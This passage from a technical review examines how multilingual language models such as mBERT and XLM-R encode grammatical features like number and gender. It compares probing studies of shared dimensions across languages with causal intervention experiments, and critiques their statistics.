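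The Gaussian probe stops improving at 250 dimensions, although the vectors clearly contain more information, so the finding that 35 dimensions are enough may partly reflect the probe's limits. The latent-variable probe is weak on small sets of dimensions. On six of the tasks, it reached 63% with 50 random dimensions, while a probe retrained on each set reached 75%.

### Shared dimensions in 43 languages

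In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) applied the simpler version of the latent-variable probe to 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. They used only the last layer of each model (mBERT, XLM-R base and XLM-R large) and split the data by lemma. For each combination of language and category, the search picked the 50 most informative dimensions. The researchers then counted how many of these each pair of languages shared.

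The average overlap was about 20%, or 10 of the 50 dimensions. If two languages each picked 50 of 768 dimensions at random, they would share 50 × 50 / 768, or about 3.3 of them (6.5%), so the actual overlap is about three times chance. The 20% appears to be an average across the models, and mBERT's own average is probably lower, since XLM-R-base shares more.

They tested the overlaps for significance with a permutation test, which estimates how often two random selections would share at least as many dimensions. With thousands of pairs, some would pass a 5% threshold by chance, so they applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

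This is a strict criterion. Two random selections share seven or more dimensions 3.7% of the time, so seven would be enough for a single pair. If the correction treats each category separately, the first of the 666 pairs for number needs a p-value below 0.000075, which takes 12 shared dimensions. A pair with the average overlap of 10 would fail, although random selections share that many less than once in a thousand cases. The table gives the percentage of language pairs that passed:

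| Category | Languages | Pairs | mBERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 42 | 861 | 4 | 27 | 70 |
| Number | 37 | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Gender | 28 | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| Tense | 26 | 325 | 8 | 23 | 12 |
| Case | 25 | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Person | 24 | 276 | 8 | 25 | 13 |
| Aspect | 18 | 153 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Mood | 15 | 105 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Definiteness | 10 | 45 | 11 | 22 | 13 |
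| Finiteness | 10 | 45 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Animacy | 8 | 28 | 14 | 57 | 32 |
| Comparison | 5 | 10 | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| Polarity | 3 | 3 | 33 | 67 | 33 |
| Possession | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For mBERT, the title *Same Neurons, Different Languages* fits number fairly well, gender to some extent, and little else. About 14% of all 3,196 pairs pass the strict test, and more than half of those concern number. Without number, 7% to 8% pass. The average overlap is 20%, which leaves 40 of a language's 50 dimensions outside the other language's set. The strict test misses some sharing, so the 0% for mood doesn't mean that languages share no more mood dimensions than random selections would. mBERT's results fit the argument in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) that the question for newer multilingual models is when languages share mechanisms, rather than whether they do.

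### Where languages share more

Stańczak and colleagues tested whether the amount of overlap was related to several properties of the languages and models. In most categories, with number and person the main exceptions, languages that distinguish more values shared fewer dimensions with the others. This pattern is plausible because a probe for a language with 12 cases has to divide its 50 dimensions among many more distinctions than a probe for a language with three.

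In XLM-R-base, languages of the same genus, such as the Baltic languages, shared more dimensions with each other than with other languages. Overlap also mostly rose with syntactic similarity, but the effects of genus and syntax are hard to separate. The correlation with syntactic similarity was strongest for animacy, which the treebanks mark almost only in Slavic languages.

The correlation with the amount of pretraining text was very high. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that more text gives better vectors, which are more entangled across languages. But part of the correlation could come from measurement noise. Languages with a lot of pretraining text also tend to have large treebanks, and a probe trained on more labelled words will choose its 50 dimensions more reliably. If the choice for Marathi is partly random, Marathi will share few dimensions with any language, regardless of how mBERT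 represents its grammar.

A simple check is to choose the dimensions separately from two halves of one language's data and count how many the two sets share. The overlap between two languages could not be expected to be much higher. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, did this for seven newer models. Without using a probe, they picked the 1% of dimensions whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For 67 English constructions, the two halves shared between 63% and 95% of the selected dimensions. They also found that, across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more of the dimensions that respond to subject-verb agreement. The study supports the link with typology but provides little evidence about how reliable mBERT's lists of 50 dimensions are.

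XLM-R-base has vectors of the same length as mBERT's but was trained on much more text, and its share of significant pairs is higher in every category except possession, where both have none. XLM-R-large was trained on the same text as XLM-R-base but is a larger model, and it generally shares fewer dimensions across languages. Stańczak and colleagues hypothesize that this is an effect of compression, in which a model with limited capacity has to learn abstractions it can reuse across languages, while a larger one can use separate dimensions.

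The evidence for this is mixed. XLM-R-base has more significant pairs than XLM-R-large in 11 of the 14 categories, but XLM-R-large is well ahead on number and part of speech, which make up almost half of all pairs. Overall, about 42% of pairs are significant in the large model and 30% in the base model. The fixed limit of 50 dimensions also affects the comparison, because XLM-R-large has longer vectors. If a feature takes up the same share of the dimensions in both models, the top 50 cover less of it in XLM-R-large, and the overlap can fall even if languages share just as much.

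Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) used the same kind of probe in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* to test whether overlap correlates with zero-shot transfer. They studied three sizes of BLOOM, a multilingual model that uses only the preceding context, at several points during training. At each point they fine-tuned the model on English and tested it on other languages. The correlation between a language's overlap with English and its transfer score was 0.53 to 0.64 for part-of-speech tagging and 0.57 to 0.72 for XNLI.

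Some of this correlation comes from checkpoints at which the model had deteriorated. In the smallest model after 600,000 training steps, and in the middle one after 400,000, the overlap almost vanished and transfer collapsed, but the models had also become worse at English. The largest model did not collapse and still showed correlations of 0.53 and 0.57, though its overlap and transfer could both be rising simply because the model was improving.

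In the smallest BLOOM model, overlap between languages for number and gender peaked in the middle layers, and overlap for all the tested features fell sharply at the last layer. mBERT and XLM-R have significant overlap at the last layer, which Wang, Minervini and Ponti attribute to the models' training to predict masked words. But Stańczak and colleagues measured only that layer, so they may have missed greater overlap lower down in mBERT, where the structural probe worked best.

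### Different rankings of the same dimensions

The number of shared dimensions also depends on how the researcher ranks them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings on layers 2, 7 and 12 of mBERT, for nine languages and 13 features. One sorts the dimensions by the size of their weights in a linear probe, and another uses the Gaussian probe with greedy search. The third, their own, needs no probe. It takes the average vector q(z) of the words with each value *z* and scores every dimension by

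r = Σ_{z,z′} |q(z) − q(z′)|

When dimensions were ranked for number by the distance between their singular and plural averages, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 at layer 7, compared with 13 expected by chance. The weight-based ranking gave less overlap between languages, and the Gaussian ranking gave almost none.

The greedy search may explain much of this gap. If two dimensions carry the same information, adding the second after the first doesn't help, so the search picks only one, and it might pick a different one for Spanish than for French. The difference of averages ranks both highly in both languages. Since Stańczak and colleagues also used a greedy search, their 20% may understate how much languages share. The difference of averages could overstate it, because it ignores how much a dimension varies, so a dimension with generally large values can rank high for every feature.

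In XLM-R, Antverg and Belinkov found that the top dimensions for different features overlapped at least as much as chance predicts, and usually more. Random selection may therefore be too weak a baseline. To show that Spanish and French share dimensions for number in particular, one would have to compare their overlap for number with the overlap between, say, Spanish number and French gender.

Antverg and Belinkov's main criticism is that researchers usually judge a ranking by how well the probe that produced it performs with the top-ranked dimensions, which mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. To separate the two, they gave each ranking to both the linear and the Gaussian probe, and added random and reversed rankings. In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, feature and layer, good rankings did better than random ones and random ones did better than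 reversed ones, as expected.

In the other combinations, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking of dimensions. The Gaussian probe sometimes did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own best dimensions. This is partly because the Gaussian probe memorises more, as its lower selectivity shows. In other cases, the Gaussian probe's assumption about how the vectors are distributed failed, and the linear probe did better even with a bad ranking. With small sets of dimensions, the linear probe was more accurate on those the Gaussian method chose than on its own top-ranked ones.

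Antverg and Belinkov also asked whether mBERT uses the dimensions that a probe finds informative. They shifted the top dimensions of a word's vector from the average for one value towards the average for another, and let the remaining layers predict the word. A shift counted as successful if the output was the same dictionary word with a different value, such as *slept* for *sleeps*. For Spanish number at layer 12, these were the success rates at the point where changing more dimensions stopped helping:

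| Ranking | Successful changes | Dimensions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 40% | 80 |
| Linear probe weights | 23% | 150 |
| Gaussian probe | 16% | 140 |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for small sets of dimensions when the test was a probe's accuracy, but usually the worst when the test was the effect on the model's output. A dimension can therefore help a probe without affecting the output much. In most cases, setting about 400 dimensions to zero at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, did not change the output.

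The comparison favours the paper's own ranking, though, because that ranking picks the dimensions where the difference of averages is largest, and the shift moves each dimension in proportion to that difference. It therefore produces bigger changes for the same number of dimensions. The result is stronger evidence that a probe's ranking is a poor guide to which dimensions the model uses than that the difference of averages is a good one. Choosing dimensions by their effect on predictions can also change which dimensions languages appear to share. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) chose them this way and found that the overlap between languages was generally smaller in masked models than in models that read from left to right.

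### Shared dimensions and shared directions

A count of shared dimensions also depends on the axes in which the vectors happen to be written. Here is an invented example with two languages and two dimensions:

| | Original axes | Axes turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Language A, plural | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Language A, singular | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Language B, plural | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
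| Language B, singular | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

In the original axes, both languages encode number in both dimensions, so the overlap is 100%. After the rotation, A uses only one dimension and B only the other, so the overlap is zero. A linear probe can read the same information in both versions, because rotating its weights along with the vectors leaves every score unchanged. The two languages use perpendicular directions in both versions, so a probe trained on A gives every noun in B a score of zero, even where the overlap is 100%.

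Two languages can also have low overlap when they use the same direction. If that direction spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions, small irregularities in the data determine which 50 rank highest. The overlap would then be near 6.5%, although a probe would transfer perfectly. Low overlap in mBERT is therefore compatible with the good transfer between languages that other studies found.

Each layer of mBERT rescales every dimension of its vectors by a separate trained factor, so the axes aren't completely arbitrary. This could lead the model to keep some features in particular dimensions. But the attention heads and feed-forward networks multiply the vectors by full matrices, which can pick up any direction equally well. The high accuracy on random subsets of dimensions also suggests that most features are not confined to a few dimensions.

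Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing directions, as Chi and colleagues did with the angles between their syntactic subspaces. Much recent work on newer models uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a long list of directions and rebuild each vector from a few of them. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces number agreement through these directions. One of them, active for plurals, raises the probability of Portuguese *são*, French *sont* and Italian *hanno*, which mean "they are" or "they have". A direction shared across languages is more meaningful than a shared position in a list of 768 numbers, although the directions found also depend on how the researchers train the autoencoder.

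## Interventions that test whether the model uses the features

Even an accurate probe doesn't show whether mBERT uses a feature. Testing that requires an intervention on the sentence or on the model's vectors. Only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed intervene in this way, and very few of the experiments below include mBERT.

### Features that cannot help but stay readable

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then froze the trained models and probed their sentence vectors for past and present tense, using test verbs that the probe had not seen in training.

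The probe was right 82.8% of the time on a bidirectional LSTM that was trained on a single tense and whose outputs were averaged over the sentence. It was right 82.9% of the time on the same kind of LSTM trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Training only on singular subjects or singular objects made similarly little difference to probes for number.

Most of the information about tense came from the static word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the models with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

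The parallel with mBERT is imperfect. Grammar helps to predict hidden words, so mBERT's training could reward the use of tense. The past-only task could not, and it also did not penalize models for keeping tense information. But the probe scores were nearly the same whether or not the feature could help with the task, so a high score for mBERT doesn't show whether it uses the feature.

### Removing a property from the vectors

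Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased properties such as word class from English BERT's vectors and measured how well BERT still predicted words. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection, which starts by training a linear classifier to predict the property. Suppose this classifier relies on a single direction w of length 1. The researcher removes the direction from every vector h:

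h′ = h − (h · w) w

With h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the product h · w is 2, so h′ is (0.8, −0.6), and h′ · w is 0. The old classifier can no longer predict the property, but a new one may find another direction that does. The researcher removes that direction too and repeats the process until a new classifier's accuracy is within one percentage point of the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

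Any damage to the vectors could hurt the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second check, they gave the correct labels back to the model as 32 extra numbers per word and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labels can explain the damage. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, with all words visible in the input. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

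| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed | Labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Fine word classes | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse word classes | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
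| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

The most convincing result is for coarse word classes. Removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions, and restoring the labels raised accuracy above its original level. A probe detects the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, where always choosing the most common label gives 59.3%, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. BERT's last step evidently doesn't need information about phrase starts, although earlier layers might.

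Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses dependency labels, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Removing the labels meant removing 738 of the vectors' 768 directions, and removing random directions did almost as much harm. In a second experiment with hidden words, the procedure nominally removed 820 directions, more than the vectors have, and the model scored 4.67% whether the directions removed were random or chosen to remove the labels.

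Masking the words makes the test more like BERT's training. The intact model then predicts 57.0% of them correctly. Removing random directions lowers this to 54.6%, and removing coarse word classes lowers it to 33.3%. Removing word classes reduces accuracy most on function words, from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. The damaged model often predicts a content word where a function word belongs, such as *rotate* for *and*.

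Removing a property sometimes did most harm at a layer other than the one where a probe read it best. For masked words, removing word classes hurt the predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, while a probe could read the classes accurately only towards the last layers. Over the six properties in the table, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to be significant, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a probe can read information the model doesn't use.

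The method removes only the information a linear classifier can find, but it also removes whatever correlates with that information. Probes on later layers sometimes recovered the removed property. The experiments cover only English and don't test case, gender or number.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Many studies remove only the direction that the original probe found. They take a large drop in the model's accuracy as a sign that it needs the feature, and a small drop as a sign that it does not. *Refit the Probe* tested whether this removes the feature by training a new probe on the altered vectors. In 58 of 60 runs with small models on artificial problems, the new probe's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original's.

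Suppose a vector stores a feature twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, y). The model's predictions get much worse if the later layers read the first number, and don't change if they read the second. The vector still contains the feature in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs it.

Repeated removal gave very different results from the shortcut. It reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In one case where the shortcut had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, repeated removal eliminated almost all of the accuracy.

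mBERT probably encodes grammatical features redundantly too, because probes on random subsets of its dimensions still predict them well. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) also points to redundancy. It trained probes with dropout, which keeps a probe from relying on one copy of the information. Interventions based on these probes showed that models used syntax in several cases where an earlier probe-based method had found no effect. If a single-direction test on mBERT found no effect, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

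### Changing gender and number in Spanish sentences

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) changed the sentences instead of the vectors. Their program changes the gender or number of one noun in a Spanish sentence from UD, then uses the dependency tree to find and change the words that must agree with it. *El programador talentoso escribió el código* ("The talented programmer wrote the code") becomes *La programadora talentosa escribió el código*. The article before *código* stays the same because it agrees with *código*.

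A Spanish speaker judged 73 of 100 altered sentences correct. For gender, the program changes only animate nouns, because an inanimate noun like *puente* ("bridge") has one fixed gender.

With both versions of every sentence, the average effect of gender on the noun's vector is

effect = (1/n) Σ [h(masculine version) − h(feminine version)]

The usual alternative to paired sentences subtracts the average vector of a treebank's feminine nouns from the average vector of its masculine nouns. This mixes gender with everything else that differs between the two groups, such as the professions they name and the sentences they occur in. In mBERT, the two methods gave nearly the same direction for number, with a cosine of 0.96 (1 means identical directions), but agreed less for gender, with a cosine of 0.80. The estimates from paired sentences also agreed better between two Spanish treebanks than the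 estimates from averages did.

The direction for gender depends on the kind of word. The effect of gender on nouns had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with its effect on adjectives, but only 0.58 with its effect on articles. A probe trained on nouns may therefore miss part of how mBERT marks gender on articles.

Amini and colleagues then used the altered sentences to test ordinary probes on mBERT, XLM-R and a Spanish GPT-2. Linear classifiers predicted a noun's gender almost perfectly from its own vector. They also scored above 90% from the vector of the special symbol that represents the whole sentence (in GPT-2, the last subword). On a test set that included altered sentences, this second score fell to about 60%.

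If half of that set consisted of altered sentences and accuracy on the others stayed at 90%, the classifiers got about 70% of the altered ones wrong, mostly by keeping the answer that suited the original sentence. A classifier that relies on context would be expected to make this error. In *La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés* ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies"), for example, the verb phrase suggests a woman even after the program has replaced *mujer* with *hombre* ("man"). Adding altered sentences to the training data improved the classifiers but did not restore their original scores. Errors by the program may explain part of the drop.

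Amini and colleagues measured the effect on predictions only in XLM-R, which is better than mBERT at guessing hidden words. They hid an article and compared XLM-R's word probabilities for the original and altered sentences. On the paper's scale, the difference was 4.85 when the noun's gender changed. Adding the average effect of gender to the hidden article's vector reduced it to 0.67. For number, the difference fell from 6.93 to 2.05, and the treebank averages did about as well as the paired sentences (1.92).

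A single shift therefore reproduces much of the effect of gender and number on XLM-R's choice of article. The shift acts on the vector from which the model predicts the word, so it doesn't show how the lower layers compute the noun's gender.

A model could pick the right German article without representing gender and case separately. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, tested this in four German and two multilingual models, not including mBERT. For one combination of gender and case at a time, they learned a change to the model's weights that favours the wrong article, such as *die* for *der*. These changes often affected articles in other combinations, and the most affected weights overlapped considerably from one change to another. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

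Another explanation is that *der* is both the masculine nominative and the feminine dative article. A change that makes *der* less probable in one use could therefore spread to the other even if the model computed gender and case before selecting the word. The training procedure was meant to keep each change specific, but the spread is only moderate evidence that these models don't use grammatical rules.

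### Swapping dimensions during verb prediction

Aaron Mueller, Yu Xia and Tal Linzen ran the most direct test on mBERT in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. They measured how much each dimension of its vectors affects the choice between a singular and a plural verb. For a sentence like "The doctor near the cars ▢ it", they computed the ratio

y = p(plural verb) / p(singular verb)

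A model that gets agreement right has a y below 1 here, because *doctor* is singular. In the swap-number intervention, the subject becomes *doctors*, and y should rise above 1. The researchers then returned to the original sentence and changed a single dimension to the value it takes in the swapped sentence. The natural indirect effect is the relative change in y, averaged over sentences and verbs:

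NIE = average of (y after the change / y before the change) − 1

Some invented probabilities show how it works:

| Sentence | Change to the vectors | p(*observe*) | p(*observes*) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor near the cars ▢ it | None | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| The doctor near the cars ▢ it | One dimension set to its value for *doctors* | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| The doctors near the cars ▢ it | None | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 |

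The indirect effect of this dimension is 0.5/0.2 − 1 = 1.5. The total effect, which comes from swapping the subject itself, is 6/0.2 − 1 = 29. A dimension with a negative indirect effect pushes the model towards the wrong verb form.

Mueller and colleagues used up to 200 constructed sentences per structure in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. In some, the verb follows its subject directly, and in others a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates them. The subject and verb each had to be a single subword, which restricted the study to common words in languages with a lot of training text. They tested XGLM, a multilingual model that reads from left to right, and mBERT, whose 13 sets of 768-dimensional vectors have 9,984 dimensions in total.

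The top dimensions for each language and structure are the 30 with the largest indirect effects. Within English, mBERT's top dimensions for one structure overlapped significantly with those for the others. They barely overlapped with the top dimensions for frequent word pairs such as *police officer*, so they seem to respond specifically to agreement.

In XGLM, the overlap between languages was significant for every pair of structures, although most of the top dimensions were still specific to one language. In mBERT, it was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other sentences that separate subject and verb. Agreement involved similar layers of mBERT in all the languages, but mostly different dimensions.

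Some of mBERT's low overlap may be noise, because its top dimensions were unstable even within English. Replacing the English words with shorter, more common ones noticeably changed the top dimensions for the same structure, more so in mBERT than in XGLM.

### A total effect near zero

The total effect was close to zero in many structures, which means that swapping the subject's number hardly changed mBERT's preference between verb forms. The researchers then changed the dimensions in groups of 96, starting with those that had the largest indirect effects. For adjacent subjects and verbs, the effect rose to about 340, then fell back towards zero as they changed the rest. It peaked when they had changed 8.7% of the dimensions in English and 2.9% in Dutch.

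Mueller and colleagues attribute this to interference. A minority of dimensions strongly favours the correct verb, while many others push weakly against it, perhaps because they serve other purposes. They infer that tests of a model's predictions underestimate how sensitive masked language models are to syntax.

The figure of 340 is hard to interpret, however. The ratio y can become very large when the singular verb has a very small probability, and a few such sentences can dominate the average. The researchers also chose the dimensions because they had large effects. Each value occurs in a real sentence, but combining several hundred of these values with unchanged values in the other dimensions may produce vectors that no real sentence has.

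So mBERT has dimensions that can strongly affect verb number, but the experiment doesn't show that the model would choose the right verb without the interference. For these sentences, the near-zero total effect better reflects how the whole model behaves.

### Why the overlap results conflict

Stańczak and colleagues found that probes for different languages often pick the same dimensions of mBERT for number, with significant overlap for 40% of language pairs. Mueller and colleagues found that languages rarely share mBERT's dimensions for verb agreement, which also depends on number. They describe the earlier work as correlational, and the two studies also differ in what they counted:

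| | Stańczak and colleagues | Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a dimension rank high | It helps a probe predict a feature label | It changes the choice of verb form |
| Dimensions considered | 768, from the last layer | 9,984, from all 13 sets of vectors |
| Dimensions selected | 50 | 30 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 3.3 dimensions | 0.09 dimensions |
| Languages | 43 | 5 |
| Sentences | Treebank text | Constructed sentences |

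The choice of layers alone could produce much of the conflict. Each layer of mBERT adds its result to the vector it receives, so the same dimension often carries similar information in layers 7 and 8. If that dimension ranks highest in layer 7 for English and in layer 8 for French, the count over all 13 sets of vectors treats it as two unrelated dimensions. This mismatch can't occur in a study of one layer. But the last layer feeds directly into word prediction, and languages may share more or less there than in the middle layers.

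The two rankings also measure different things. A dimension may mark plural nouns in both English and French without affecting the verb in either language. A probing study would count it as shared, but it would not appear in the verb experiment. The verb experiment can also find dimensions that the probing study misses, because a greedy search skips redundant dimensions that the model may use.

Shorter lists are less stable, so comparing 30 dimensions instead of 50 probably lowered the overlap. The choice of languages should have raised it, because Mueller and colleagues used mostly related languages with large Wikipedias, and Stańczak and colleagues found more overlap for languages with more training text. The small number of languages therefore can't explain the low overlap for verbs.

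Both results could be right. mBERT can encode number in some of the same last-layer dimensions across languages while using mostly different dimensions in each language to choose a verb. Applying the swap to the 50 dimensions that a probe selects in the last layer would show how many of those also affect the verb.

### Probe scores and grammatical accuracy

If models with higher probe scores were also better at grammar, a probe score would be at least indirect evidence that a model uses what the probe finds. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are better at English grammar, using 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues trained a structural probe and two variants on each model, one of which predicts the head of every word.

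They compared the scores with accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one detail, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

None of the three probe scores significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and a correlation across 32 models must reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a modest link is still possible for that probe. The estimated relationship for the probe that predicts heads was zero.

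Only 1 of BLiMP's 13 phenomena, the agreement of words like *themselves*, showed a significant relationship, and only for the structural probe and its closest variant. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that even this reflects syntax. They also trained a control probe to recover distances between static word vectors, and it predicted accuracy on irregular word forms surprisingly well. So a probe can correlate with a single phenomenon without containing any syntactic information.

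They also looked at individual sentences from some of the hardest sets, including subject-verb agreement. For each sentence, they recorded whether the probe found the link that decides grammaticality, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model scored the grammatical sentence higher. The two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of cases. The mismatches could come from the probe, since structural probes often miss links interrupted by a distracting noun, or from the model, which may get a pair right without building a tree.

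The wider literature shows a similar mismatch. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, the 85% success rate of probing studies hardly varies between phenomena, whereas models' median accuracy on BLiMP is above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for argument structure and for binding (which words a pronoun can refer to). The comparison is crude because a study counts as a success whether its probe did well or only fairly well.

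### Shared features and directions in newer models

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues looked for representations of grammar shared across languages in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and ranked the autoencoder's directions by their influence on grammatical probes in 23 languages. Languages shared up to half of the top 32 directions for a concept. One direction was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

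Different grammatical values, such as plural and past tense, shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual directions. Masculine and singular shared 40.6%, perhaps because many words mark both. The paper computes these figures differently from the overlap between languages, but they suggest that much of that overlap is specific to a concept. The counts of shared dimensions in mBERT lack this kind of comparison.

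Deleting every direction shared by at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of the probes on Llama to 61%, and deleting only the most widely shared quarter of these directions reduced it to 64%. This shows that the probes depend on these directions, but it doesn't show whether Llama does. A new probe might also recover some of the lost accuracy, as in *Refit the Probe*.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the effect on a model's output by forcing a single direction to an unusually high value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the intended feature, for instance from present to past tense, and seldom affected others. For some concepts, one direction was not enough. They had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and the output sometimes broke down. Some directions that strongly influenced the probes did not affect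 the translations as strongly.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, skipped the probes and searched directly for directions that control predictions. They studied 15 languages in four models: mGPT, tiny-aya-base and two small versions of Llama 3.2. In a pair such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", let b and s be the vectors at the same position in the two sentences. The method replaces b by

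b + (s · a − b · a) a

which moves b to the value of s along the direction a and leaves everything else alone. Training adjusts a until the swap makes the model predict *are* instead of *is*. The researchers then applied the direction they had learned in one language to sentences in another.

The directions transferred between languages for number agreement, pronoun gender and questions like "what she saw", in which the object has moved to the front. In all four models, the effect was significantly stronger than when the researchers applied a direction to a different construction or paired the sentences with unrelated words. The effect also appeared between languages with different scripts.

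Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax at every position tested. However, these languages also tended to share subwords and related vocabulary, and Boguraev and colleagues didn't have enough data to separate these factors. In mGPT, the only model for which they could check, the amount of training text in a language had little to do with transfer for two of the three constructions.

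Changing a model's output by intervening on a direction doesn't establish that the model uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024, as *Refit the Probe* notes, that such a swap can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The training here also rewards any direction that changes the output, and the sentences all come from templates. Success on other languages and new words makes an accidental direction less likely, but doesn't show that the models need this one.

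These findings support shared grammar in recent models, but they don't carry over to mBERT. All six models in these two studies process text from left to right, as XGLM does, while mBERT processes it in both directions. In an experiment that compared XGLM with mBERT, languages shared agreement dimensions in XGLM but shared few in mBERT. None of these studies trained a direction on mBERT's verb predictions in one language and tested it in another, which would avoid the problem of comparing dimensions one by one.
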